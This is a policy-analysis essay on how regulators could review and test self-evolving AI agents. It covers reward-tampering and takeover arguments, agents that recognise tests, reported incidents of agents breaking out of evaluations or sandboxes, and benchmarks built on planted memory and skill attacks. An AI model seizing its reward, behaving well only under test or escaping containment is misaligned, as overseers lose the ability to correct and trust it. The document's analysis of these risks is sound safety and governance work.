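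In their July response, *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) start from the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration. Under that principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They go further and want society to prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objects that precaution ignores the benefits lost by forgoing a technology. One of his examples is the suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine over a risk of blood clots, when COVID itself caused far more of them. The declaration partly answers his objection by requiring that measures be cost-effective. Asking five questions about an agent takes little effort, and precaution is a good enough reason to do it. But precaution is a poor guide to which agents a regulator should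 hold up for months, because a sufficiently imaginative expert can describe a catastrophe for almost any of them.

The reply's second argument is that testing will be "phenotypic", meaning that testers can see what a complex system does but not why, as a breeder sees an animal but not its genes. They may therefore miss rare catastrophic failures. By a standard statistical rule, an agent that passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence, which would mean about 3,000 failures in a million similar tasks.

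Boudry grants that this is a risk but answers that breeders worked this way for millennia. Breeders raised their animals a few at a time, though, while a flaw in a popular agent is in every copy from the first day. But the concern applies to any system whose workings testers can't inspect, including one that never changes, so it is a reason to test all such systems more carefully, not just evolvable AI.

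Müller and his co-authors also cite experiments in which AI systems replicated themselves without explicit instructions or by exploiting weaknesses in the host computer. In April, according to The Brighter Side of News, the researchers had written that no known agent was capable of full self-replication. They acknowledge that the newer results don't come from evolution. The experiments make an ecosystem possible but don't show that one is forming.

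Boudry is more convincing about where AI development is now, since nearly all the examples are of breeding. But breeding can still be unsafe. AFlow's search left its coding agent far less likely to refuse malicious requests. A trigger that required signs of an ecosystem would have missed this and the other cases of misevolution. Ordinary safety tests caught these cases, so they aren't examples of the rare failures that worry Müller and his co-authors.

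Both sides of the dispute want to keep self-replicating agents out of the wild, and Boudry endorses a ban on releasing them. Of the five properties, autonomous replication therefore has the broadest support for triggering a review on its own.

### Counting computation

Thresholds for training computation are much simpler to apply. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single arithmetic step. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, reviews the main examples. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOPs, and some researchers have proposed a line at 10²⁶. Regulators can estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

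C ≈ 6ND

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens, so C is about 3.6 × 10²⁵. This is above the European threshold but below the higher one.

A developer can calculate training computation before training begins, with little room for dispute. Osogami accepts that it predicts the abilities of most existing language models fairly well, because they share a basic design. But the thresholds are arbitrary, and a better design can achieve the same abilities with less computation.

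For self-evolving agents, the bigger problem is that the figure leaves out the scaffold. Continual Harness and the Hermes-based system ran on the same model, so both would fall on the same side of a threshold, although only Continual Harness changed itself much. Computation is also a poor guide to whether a model can replicate itself. By the 6ND rule, training the first of Hintze's self-replicating models took at most about 6 × 10¹³ FLOPs, less than a hundred-billionth of the European threshold.

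The threshold can also cover systems that barely change. The housing chatbot might run on a model trained with well over 10²⁵ FLOP, although in the EU the resulting duties would fall on the model's provider, not the housing association.

Regulators could also count inference computation, which a model uses when it runs. Osogami thinks this measure would fail for advanced agents. An agent can store the result of one run and use it in another, so it is hard to say where a run ends. It can also find a good solution by a long search and then fine-tune its model to produce that solution in one step, which would reduce its computation per task while increasing its ability.

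### Counting actions

In a position paper from IBM Research in Tokyo, Osogami proposes regulating agents by how far they operate autonomously. He is concerned with human extinction and irreversible global catastrophe, especially from long-term planning agents. He would regulate the actions available to an agent because developers know which actions they have made available, whereas nobody can list every state of the world that might lead to such an outcome.

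The developer would first remove any action that is dangerous by itself. The regulator would then set a limit, T, on how many of the remaining actions the agent may take in a row. In the simplest version, T actions in a row are acceptable once there is enough evidence that all sequences of up to T − 1 actions have very low risk. For example, if agents had a good record with 49 actions, they could take 50. On reaching the limit, the agent would have to stop or continue under human supervision.

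A developer would submit the list of permitted actions, the proposed limit, an explanation of how to count towards it, and the safety evidence from shorter sequences. For agents that work together, Osogami would combine their actions into a single graph and limit its size. He says he has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance.

Osogami's limit on consecutive actions could work well for an agent that starts each job afresh, but it doesn't restrict what an agent with memory carries over to the next sequence. If a person had approved every round of the customer service simulation, the count would have restarted each time while the bad lesson about refunds stayed in memory. Osogami criticises inference limits because agents can store results between runs, but his own limit has the same weakness.

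Saved skills also complicate a limit on actions, because one call to a skill can carry out many actions. If each call counted as one action, an agent like Continual Harness could do more and more within the same limit as its skill library grew. Osogami leaves developers to define an action, subject to the regulator's review, and they would have an obvious interest in a definition that lets their agents do more within the limit.

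A strict count would also catch a lot of routine work. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls to fix one bug in an isolated folder. Osogami would allow developers to count only actions that affect the outside world, which would exempt most of these calls.

### The same agents under each trigger

Rana and Singh don't supply a rule for the property test, so it needs one before the triggers can be compared. One possible rule would require a review if an agent's experience can change what persists and the agent can act on the outside world. Replication without human approval would also trigger a review on its own. Selection pressure wouldn't affect the decision, since nearly every product is under some, but it would help testers choose what to look for. The table applies this rule alongside a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs and an invented limit of 100 outward actions in a row.

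| System | Computation | Actions | Properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing chatbot on a very large model | Review | No review | No review |
| Expenses assistant on a small model, 20 actions per claim | No review | No review | Review |
| Coding agent on a small model that makes 500 changes to a live website and keeps no memory | No review | Review | No review |
| Hintze's tiny models in their sandbox | No review | No review | Review |

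Only the property rule would trigger a review of the expenses assistant, which most resembles the agents that misevolved. It would not trigger a review of the coding agent, which could do serious damage in an afternoon without learning anything, or of a fixed model that was dangerous from the start. Rana and Singh accept that existing checks on capability, cybersecurity and intended use remain necessary, so their assessment would have to supplement them.

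The rule would also cover too many systems. Hintze's sandboxed models are harmless, and an exemption for isolated research could exclude them. Persistent assistants are a larger group. Many keep notes that change how they act later, and those changes may be harmless, as in the OpenClaw experiment on Moltbook. The Hermes-based system would also need a review, although it almost never saved anything.

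A regulator could narrow the group by measuring how often an agent changes its stored state and how much its later actions depend on those changes. A short trial would have been enough to measure both for the Hermes-based system. But someone has to build and run the agent first, and the results can change afterwards. If the housing association later switched on a memory feature and let the chatbot book repairs, the chatbot would need a review it hadn't needed at release.

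## Review before an agent is built

A regulator can measure how much an agent changes only after someone has built it, which may be too late for some agents. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024) that developers should not be allowed to build "sufficiently capable" long-term planning agents, and that governments should tightly control the resources for building them. Their co-authors include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

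Michael Cohen, the lead author, discussed the argument on a podcast from the Center for AI Policy. A long-term planning agent is an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to serve a given goal better over a long time. His main example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which software gives the agent's results a score, called the reward, and the agent learns to act in ways that raise it.

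The argument is that testing can't show that an agent of this kind is safe, so nobody should build one until some other method can. Such an agent gains from taking control of its own reward. A capable one can recognise a test and behave well until it is over, so passing is weak evidence of safety. A test realistic enough to fool the agent might also give it a real chance to escape.

### Control of the reward

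Suppose a developer trains a very capable expenses agent and gives it a point whenever the claims portal displays the word "accepted". As long as the agent only files claims, it can't tell whether the points come from filing good claims or from the word itself, because both explanations predict the same results. If it edited the portal to display "accepted" and the points kept coming, it would have found an easier source of reward. It would then also gain from stopping anyone who might undo the edit.

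Cohen had developed this reasoning with Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne in an earlier paper, *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. The reasoning assumes that the agent forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do, and gathers information when the benefits outweigh the downsides. It also assumes that the agent does not rule out in advance that interfering with its reward would benefit it, that it can test this without giving up much, and that some way of taking over exists.

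An invented calculation shows why the time horizon matters. Honest work earns 0.9 points a day on average, and full control of the reward would earn 1 point a day. Taking control needs ten days without reward, succeeds with probability p, and leaves the agent with nothing if it fails. Over a horizon of H days, the attempt pays if

p(H − 10) > 0.9H

Over 100 days, the chance of success, p, would have to be greater than 1, which is impossible. Over 1,000 days, it would only have to be above about 91%. An agent with a 50% chance would keep filing claims and would look the same as an agent with no interest in its reward. If the developer then made it more capable, its earlier good behaviour would give no warning.

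The assumption about interfering with the reward is the easiest to doubt. Many people would refuse a machine that gave them any experience they chose, and Cohen admits that nobody understands the brain well enough to explain why. He thinks reinforcement learners are different because their algorithms are designed to maximise reward. But training might instead produce an agent that habitually files good claims without trying to earn points.

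Some evidence suggests that agents try to find out how they are scored. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to have done this mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. This is still far short of seizing the scorer and defending it against people.

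Cohen accepts that some long-term planning agents would be harmless or even "magnificent", but claims that nobody knows how to make those without making harmful ones. He has also proposed a design that avoids the problem by shortening the agent's planning horizon. The agent works with a person in a sealed room and is designed to maximize only the reward in the current episode, which ends before the door opens, so nothing it does to the outside world can increase that reward. This would be inconvenient for a business that needed its agent to deal with customers all day, but a reviewer could check the main safeguard from the design, before anyone had trained the agent.

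### How much a passed test is worth

Current models can sometimes recognise a test, which makes a pass weaker evidence of safety. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent is dangerous. Safe agents always pass the test, and dangerous ones pass only if they recognise it. If a dangerous agent would recognise the test 5% of the time, a pass lowers the reviewer's estimate to about 0.6%. At 95%, a pass lowers it only to about 9.5%. Repeating the test adds little if the agent can recognise it by the same signs each time.

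Osogami adds that an agent might behave well until a set date, or until its supervisors stopped paying attention. Cohen worries that researchers could publish hundreds of papers showing that a trick works on existing agents, none of which would apply to the first agent that recognized the trick.

Testers could instead give the agent real opportunities inside a secure enclosure. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now thinks it should train its most advanced models without live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the enclosure. It tightened these controls after the Hugging Face attack, which had begun in an evaluation. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* recounts that in September an agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. So a test or a training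 run can cause harm outside the laboratory. But people detected and stopped both incidents, and the claim that a future test could end in permanent loss of control is an extrapolation.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks that behaved badly during limited internal use, in ways the company's existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole runs, and then restored limited access. It concludes that developers should release systems in stages and learn from each one. Cohen could instead cite the episode as evidence that tests miss bad behavior. Learning in stages works well if people can still switch the system off after each failure, but Cohen doubts they could do so with more capable agents.

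### Deciding which agents are too capable

A ban needs a definition of "sufficiently capable", which is hard to establish by testing because an agent that hides its intentions during a test could also hide its abilities. Cohen suggests listing the capabilities an agent would need to escape human control, then estimating the resources and type of training that would produce them. He would exempt systems that purely imitate people. When the interviewer raised training computation as an indicator, Cohen called it crude but usable, and mentioned limits from 10 to the power of "20 something" to "30 something" FLOPs. Limits at the low end would cover many existing models, while those at the high end might cover none for years.

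*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes measuring agency separately from intelligence, along three dimensions: how rigid an agent's preferences are, how independently it operates and how persistently it pursues a goal. Researchers would estimate these from patterns inside the model, and regulators could set a ceiling on them. Examining the model's internals might reveal an agent that was behaving well only for the test. However, researchers can do this only after the model has been trained. A persistent agent might also keep its goal in a memory file, where a measurement of the model alone would not find it.

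In November 2026, OpenAI suggested another measure, perplexity, to be used alongside other evaluations. It shows how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

Perplexity is calculated from the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next in a text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens, so lower is better. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) explains that developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each successive threshold. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step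 reasoning. They also wouldn't capture gains from a better scaffold, and training computation has the same main weakness as a trigger.

### Whether today's agents fit the definition

In 2024, Cohen called chatbots an "unholy hybrid" because they were technically reinforcement learners but got most of their ability from imitating human text. Developers have since moved closer to his main example by using reinforcement learning to train models for long tasks. Even so, a model that learned to finish a two-day programming job doesn't necessarily have any preference about what happens next year.

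A review before training would miss some persistent agents. A developer could train a model only on short tasks, and a customer could then put it in a scaffold that reloads the same goal and an updated plan every morning for a year. The combined system would pursue a long-term goal, but it is unclear whether the customer would count as having "designed" a long-term planning agent. For these systems, the review would have to happen when someone assembles the agent.

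### What a ban would cost

Cohen accepts that his rule would stop some harmless systems, and he would relax it as the science improved. But some of that science may have to come from studying the agents themselves, since OpenAI built its new tests from failures it saw in agents already in use.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers a general pause on AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He cites AI's benefits and the danger that authoritarian states would develop it first. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a US bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. The IFP, a policy institute, lists conditions for near-term rules on automated AI research that would be hard for a ban to meet: the rules should barely slow the spread of existing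 capabilities, not put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, and not create a regulator that is easy to misuse.

The case for a ban is strongest for agents that could plausibly defeat their overseers, because a mistake with one might be impossible to correct. The case is weak for the persistent assistants now on sale, because ordinary tests have exposed many of their faults and their developers can usually repair or withdraw them. But nobody has a dependable way to tell when an assistant has become an agent that could plausibly defeat its overseers.

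### Narrower prohibitions

Several proposals also call for acting early but prohibit less. Two of them are statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), neither of which is law. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) came from a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing in March 2024. Its first red line rules out AI systems that can copy or improve themselves without explicit human "approval and assistance". This covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. The statement puts the burden of proof on developers, who might meet it with rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from a later meeting in Venice, adds that developers must demonstrate to their national authorities that they will not cross such lines.

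Read literally, the Beijing red line already prohibits many self-evolving agents, including Continual Harness, which edited itself without human help. Approving a list of permitted changes in advance might count as "approval", but hardly as "assistance". The scientists may have meant to prohibit only the creation of new models or complete systems, in which case an agent could still rewrite its expenses skill. A regulator who adopted the wording would have to decide which reading applies.

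Mitchell, Ghosh, Luccioni and Pistilli (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, set the limit by how much control people give up. They rank systems from those whose output has no effect on what the program does next to those that write and run new code without human constraints. They argue that risks to people rise with each step, and see no clear benefit at the top to justify them. Unlike Cohen's argument, theirs doesn't depend on an agent scheming to protect its reward, because an obedient agent with too much freedom can do harm through a simple error. But "without constraints" needs as much definition as "sufficiently capable". Continual Harness, for example, wrote and ran its own programs but could only use them to play games.

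Amodei has proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help build a more capable successor, according to Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*. He would also require a risk assessment before training. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself plans to try a wait of only 14 days. A wait helps only if people have a method that can find problems in that time.

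### Safety cases for training

Another option is to let developers proceed if they can justify doing so in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. A test report only gives results, but in a safety case developers must explain why those results support the conclusion and what else must be true for it to hold.

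OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration and doubts that safety cases for AI training can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. By November it had introduced safety cases internally, as company policy rather than a legal duty.

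Suppose a team wants to continue a run for another 1,000 steps. Its main claim might be that those steps won't cause serious harm outside the training environment. The guidelines, which 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes in detail, suggest the supporting claims that it would need:

- The training doesn't reward bad behaviour. The team would show that it had checked the data and the graders, repaired exercises that a model could pass by cheating, and looked for signs that the model recognises tests.
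- A badly behaved model can't get out. The evidence would be several layers of isolation and continual attempts to break them.
- If it does get out, people will notice in time. Monitors would have to catch known kinds of misbehaviour, and the run would pause automatically if nobody answered a priority alert by a deadline.
- These claims remain true. If someone discovers a new security hole, the company must be ready to stop every run that relied on the old argument.

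A second person looks for flaws and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. This precaution is useful because the people who write the case usually want the training run to go ahead.

Safety cases partly answer Cohen's objection to testing, because their claims about isolation and monitoring don't depend on the model being honest during a test. But they assume that the safeguards fail independently. If isolation fails once in 100 attempts and monitoring misses one escape in 20, then under that assumption both fail together once in 2,000 attempts. A model clever enough to escape may also be clever enough to avoid notice. In the worst case, the monitor misses every escape, and both safeguards fail once in 100 attempts.

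Evidence from smaller runs has a similar limit. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Small runs can expose faulty graders and gaps in containment using less compute, but they can't show how a model will behave once it is capable enough to benefit from misbehaving.

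Reviewing a training run in stages suits gradual changes better than approving it once at the start. Shao and colleagues could see a model's safety decline during training because they tested it every ten steps. However, a safety case for training doesn't cover the memories and skills that an agent acquires afterwards, which would need a separate argument.

### A precedent from weapons

Since 2012, the US Department of Defense has required senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before the armed forces field them. The requirement is in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the department reissued in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator.

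At the first review there is no weapon to test, so the officials examine the design and the plans. They check that commanders will be able to exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force, and that the design limits where and how long the weapon can engage targets and reduces the likelihood and consequences of failure. They also want a realistic plan for testing and a preliminary legal review. At the second review they look for evidence that the finished weapon meets these requirements.

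A reviewer could ask similar questions about an unbuilt agent, including how long its horizon is, which of its parts can change, who can stop it, and how its developer will test it after it changes. The answers could reveal that the developer has no plan for finding out whether the agent is safe, which is a good reason to withhold permission. Even good answers wouldn't prove that the agent is safe.

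The precedent has limits. The department reviews weapons that it wants to use, so it isn't an independent regulator. The directive exempts several categories, including some defensive systems under human supervision, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews for urgent military need. Little information about individual reviews is public, so it is hard to judge how often they have stopped or changed a design.

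The directive also requires a new senior review if a modified weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment differ substantially from those that officials approved. Smaller changes still require new tests to confirm that the safety features work, and the Congressional Research Service's primer on the policy gives machine learning as an example of what could make these tests necessary. This is manageable for a weapon whose software is updated twice a year, but an agent that saves new skills every hour would need either almost constant testing or a rule that keeps each new skill out of use until someone has tested it.

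## Testing an agent that will go on changing

Reviewers need to be able to test an agent that keeps changing, whether its new skills go straight into use or wait for approval. A longitudinal test repeats the same safety checks on an agent while it works and learns. This takes longer and costs more than testing once, and researchers have so far built only parts of such a test.

### The procedure

Chen and colleagues propose an eight-step loop: seed, adapt, delay, trigger, expose, repair, probe and continue. Testers could apply it to the expenses assistant if they added a few controls.

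Chen and colleagues would first freeze the assistant and record its starting state. The record has to include the model version, standing instructions, memories, skills, tools and permissions. It also has to include any outside documents the memories link to, since edits to a linked document changed the behaviour of one agent, Ash, while its memory file stayed the same. They would also record where each stored item came from, what it may authorise, when it expires and how to undo it.

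The testers then run a fixed set of safety tests to get a baseline. Some of the tests should come in pairs, such as a claim with a manager's approval and the same claim without it. Otherwise an assistant that refused every claim would look perfectly safe.

The assistant then files a few hundred claims and keeps whatever memories and skills it forms. After every 50 claims, the testers run the same safety tests on a copy, because the original might learn from them, and then delete the copy. Several assistants should start from the same state, since one that meets an odd claim early may develop differently from the others. A frozen assistant should also take the tests each time. If its results change too, the cause is probably something outside the agent, such as an update to the claims portal.

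Chen and colleagues suggest a measure called boundary drift:

BD_t = d(b(A_0), b(A_t))

Here b(A_t) is the agent's list of decisions on the fixed tests at step t, and d is a distance measure that the testers choose in advance. If d counts changed decisions, an assistant that decides 8 of 100 cases differently has a drift of 8. But the assistant might now refuse five improper claims it used to approve, and approve three it used to refuse. The testers therefore have to look at the direction of each change as well as the total.

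A second proposed measure is the share of refusals, corrections and near misses that the agent keeps or consults when it chooses an update. It could give early warning of a failure like the one in the refund simulation. Chen and colleagues present both measures as proposals, not as established. They also warn that the scoring has to stay fixed, because otherwise a better score may only mean that the scoring has become easier.

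Testers should also attack the assistant, but in a separate set of runs, because an agent's response to planted material doesn't show how often it would go wrong by itself. They might plant a note that reads, "Claims under £100 need no receipt." The assistant does unrelated work for a while and then receives an ordinary claim for £80. The claim contains no improper request, so if the assistant files it without a receipt, the stored note is the likely cause.

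The testers then remove the note and everything they can find that derives from it, and repeat the tests. Finally, they let the assistant resume learning for a set number of updates and test it again.

This last stage can catch an influence that the clean-up missed, such as a skill the assistant built from the note before the testers deleted it. If none of the tests calls that skill, the assistant passes. A month later, it might review its records, notice that small claims go through without receipts, and write the note again. Chen and colleagues would report such a relapse separately from a similar failure whose origin nobody can trace. They would also state how long the test ran and which parts of the system the testers couldn't inspect.

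### Benchmarks that cover parts of it

None of the benchmarks that Chen and colleagues compare covers the whole procedure. *HarnessSafe* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers the planting and triggering stages most broadly. In its 328 cases, harmful content enters an agent, survives in memories, skills, tools, session summaries or shared files, and may affect a later, innocent task. The content can also move from a memory into a skill, or from an agent to a sub-agent.

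The team scored each run by how far the attack got. A run scored 100 if the agent never touched the harmful content, 20 if it attempted the unsafe action with no evidence that it succeeded, and 0 if the whole attack succeeded.

The results depended on the model and the scaffold together. Attacks succeeded in 3.96% of scored runs when GPT-5.6 Sol ran in OpenAI's Codex CLI, but in 16.93% when it ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Within Claude Code, the rate ranged from 1.27% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 54.26% with MiniMax M2.5. A reviewer therefore can't assume that a model's result in one scaffold applies in another. The team ran each case once, with the most permissive unattended settings each scaffold supported, so these figures don't estimate how often attacks succeed in ordinary use.

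Two agents with similar attack success rates can also differ in how much harmful content they retain. Attacks succeeded in 10.08% of runs on OpenCode and 10.81% on Hermes Agent. Failed attacks on OpenCode often stopped when the agent had only seen the harmful content, while more of those on Hermes stopped after the content had influenced the agent or when it attempted an unsafe action. This difference matters mainly for persistent agents, because an attack that stops late may leave harmful content in storage for later runs.

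Zhang's team also tested the attack with one part removed at a time. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code and 279 cases that they could run under every condition.

| Condition | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Full attack | 25.8% |
| Harmless content in place of the harmful content | 0.4% |
| Harmful content unable to persist | 2.5% |
| No later task to trigger it | 0.0% |
| Stored content cleaned before the later task | 1.8% |

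This is good evidence that the stored content caused the failures, and that removing it works in the short term. But the agents didn't go on learning afterwards. The testers also knew exactly what they had planted and where, which an operator in a real incident wouldn't know.

Cleaning is harder once the agent has turned the content into something else. Chen and colleagues cite SkillJack, an experiment on agents that distil skills from records of past tasks. After the experimenters deleted the source records, 80.0% of the skill-based attacks still succeeded. In EVOMAL, another test they review, eight planted skills led to between 31 and 64 new malicious ones, depending on the model. EVOMAL also continues for five rounds after testers remove the original material, which makes it the closest of these benchmarks to the last stage of the procedure, although it doesn't prove that everything derived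 from that material is gone.

Removing too much is also a problem, because a wiped assistant would pass the safety tests but its owner would have to teach it everything again. *MemSecBench* (2026) has agents store harmful material, act on it and then try to forget it. The main difficulty in selective repair was keeping the harmless memories intact. Chen and colleagues report a similar problem with SafeEvolve, a defence that repairs or retires unsafe skills. In tests on two set-ups, it cut the rate of harm carried into new sessions from 21.33% to 4.00%, but success on useful work in those sessions fell from 53.33% to 40.67%.

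The study that introduced SafeEvolve also shows why a baseline is necessary. In two set-ups, the rate of harm in fresh sessions was 16.0% before any malicious learning tasks, 35.3% after three and 41.3% after nine. Without the baseline, a tester might attribute the whole 41.3% to what the agents had learned.

Other benchmarks don't involve an attacker. *PerMemSafe* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that build up memories of a user over long conversations. An answer that is safe for most people can be dangerous for a particular user, such as a peanut recipe for someone who mentioned an allergy in passing three months earlier. As An and colleagues point out, such facts often emerge indirectly and change over time, so a test without the user's history can't detect the danger. The benchmark also measures helpfulness, because an agent could otherwise do well by refusing to suggest any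 recipes. It doesn't test whether anyone can undo or delete a bad memory.

*When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) compares agents that have harmless memories of a user with agents that have none. Harmful requests succeeded more often in most categories when the agents had memories. Safety fell least for Mem0, which stores fairly abstract memories, and fell a lot for systems that keep detailed records of events. Testing with an empty memory would therefore have made most of these agents look safer than they are once they have memories of a user.

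### What a clean result proves

Suppose one fixed version of an agent has a probability p of failing each test, and the tests are independent. The chance that it passes all n of them is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound on the failure rate, at 95% confidence:

p ≈ 3/n

For example, an assistant that passes 3,000 tests without a failure could still fail once in every 1,000 uses, or 100 times in 100,000 uses. This may be acceptable if each failure is a misfiled taxi receipt, but not if it is an irreversible payment to a stranger.

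The bound also assumes that the tests resemble real use and don't repeat each other. HarnessSafe's 328 cases come from 79 basic designs, and Zhang and colleagues say that variants of one design are not independent samples. If an agent passed every case, the formula would give a bound of 0.9% with n = 328 but 3.8% with n = 79. Neither bound would apply to ordinary use, because the researchers chose the cases to cover different kinds of attack.

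A clean result also applies only to the version that produced it. Establishing the same 0.1% bound for ten successive versions would take 30,000 tests. Testers can find large changes with far fewer tests. If an update raises the failure rate to 5%, a set of 60 independent tests has about a 95% chance of catching at least one failure. A sensible schedule might therefore combine a small set of tests after every batch of updates with a much larger set from time to time. Rare failures could still go unnoticed between the larger sets.

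To estimate the risk from later updates, suppose that each one independently has a probability q of breaking something the tests had shown to be safe. Over k updates, the chance of at least one break is

1 − (1 − q)^k

With q = 0.5% and k = 200, this comes to about 63%. An agent that saved one skill an hour would make 200 updates in less than nine days. This is also only an illustration, because the 0.5% is invented. Chen and colleagues find that existing studies don't establish how often agents drift without an attacker.

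The independence assumption is doubtful as well. Without it, the same q and k are consistent with any answer from 0.5% to 100%. The answer is 0.5% if all 200 updates share a single hidden fault, so that either all of them break safety or none does. It is 100% if exactly one of the 200 always breaks safety and which one is random. Real updates probably depend on each other in more complicated ways. A bad lesson makes similar lessons more likely, as happened with the refunds, while a later correction might repair the damage.

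*Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) describes another difficulty, which is that some updates are unsafe only in combination. In its opening example, two changes to an agent together give a user access he shouldn't have.

The expenses assistant could fail in the same way. Suppose its employer lets it file claims under £50 without approval, and it saves a skill for doing so. It later learns to split large claims into smaller ones because the portal processes them faster. Each skill might pass its own test, but together they would let a £400 claim through without approval. Two hundred updates make 19,900 possible pairs, not counting larger groups. Testing the whole agent at intervals is more practical than testing every combination, but it will only find failures in the combinations that the test tasks happen to use.

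### What a proof can cover

A mathematical proof would avoid the problem of sampling because it could cover every input. But Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, states that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given behavioural property, unless every program has the property or none does.

No checker can always tell whether a program will ever make an unapproved payment. If one could, we could take any harmless calculation and write a program that runs it and then makes an unapproved payment. The program would make the payment only if the calculation finished, so the checker could tell whether any given calculation will ever finish. Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can do that.

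An agent that can write any code for its own use may become almost any program, so no single procedure can correctly judge all its possible successors. Some agents may still be verifiable despite this theoretical limit. Strictly, the limit applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, though a real agent has far too many possible states to check one by one. A verifier can also avoid the limit by rejecting some safe programs.

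Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEVerA*, take this approach. In their system, a language model writes each new version of an agent as a program. Whenever the program calls a model, it attaches a contract, a precise condition that the output has to meet. Software checks each output and rejects those that break the contract. If necessary, it uses a fallback that a verifier has already proved to be acceptable. The verifier also has to prove that the whole program, f, satisfies the user's specification:

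for every input x, if Φ(x) is true, then Ψ(x, f(x)) is true

Φ defines which inputs are valid, and Ψ defines what the program's output must satisfy. If the verifier can't complete the proof, the system discards the program and the language model writes another. The proof holds for any values of the model's parameters, so later training can change how well the agent does its job without breaking the specification.

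Banerjee's team tested SEVerA on four kinds of task and found no violations. One was airline customer service, with rules about matters such as refunds and booking changes. The team cites earlier work in which unconstrained agents broke rules of this kind in 68% to 76% of interactions. Using the small model Qwen3-8B, SEVerA broke no rules but passed only 52.6% of the airline tasks, so an agent can follow every formal rule and still fail to help the customer.

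For the expenses assistant, the specification might require an approval record before any claim goes to the portal. This would have stopped the skill that lost its approval step, if the assistant could submit claims only through a verified program. But it would also block the claim for the trip that the manager approved by telephone, and it would let a forged record through if the checker accepted it. Some important requirements, such as not misleading the user, are very hard to write as a formal condition. Banerjee and colleagues guarantee only what the user has specified, and only if the checkers the user supplies are sound.

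The agent also must not be able to edit its verifier, because it could then make the verifier approve anything. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), written by the developers of an agent that rewrites its own scaffold, recommends keeping safeguards outside the scaffold and reviewing new code before use.

A theoretical result also supports outside control. Chen and colleagues cite *Devil's Moltbook*, which argues that, under its formal assumptions, a system can't continuously evolve itself, stay completely isolated and keep its safety unchanged all at once. They treat this as a design constraint, not a law that holds for every real agent. In practice, a developer might have to pause updates at times or allow outside correction.

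### Agents that recognise a test

Most of the procedure depends on how an agent behaves during a test, though proofs don't. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell evaluations from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts. Given one of each, the better models usually rated the evaluation as more likely to be a test. Gemini 2.5 Pro would do so about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline. Models and people both did better on agent tasks than on ordinary chat.

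The experiment shows that these models could recognise many tests when asked to, but not how often they do so unprompted or whether they then behave differently. The models are more than a year old, and newer ones may well be better at recognising tests.

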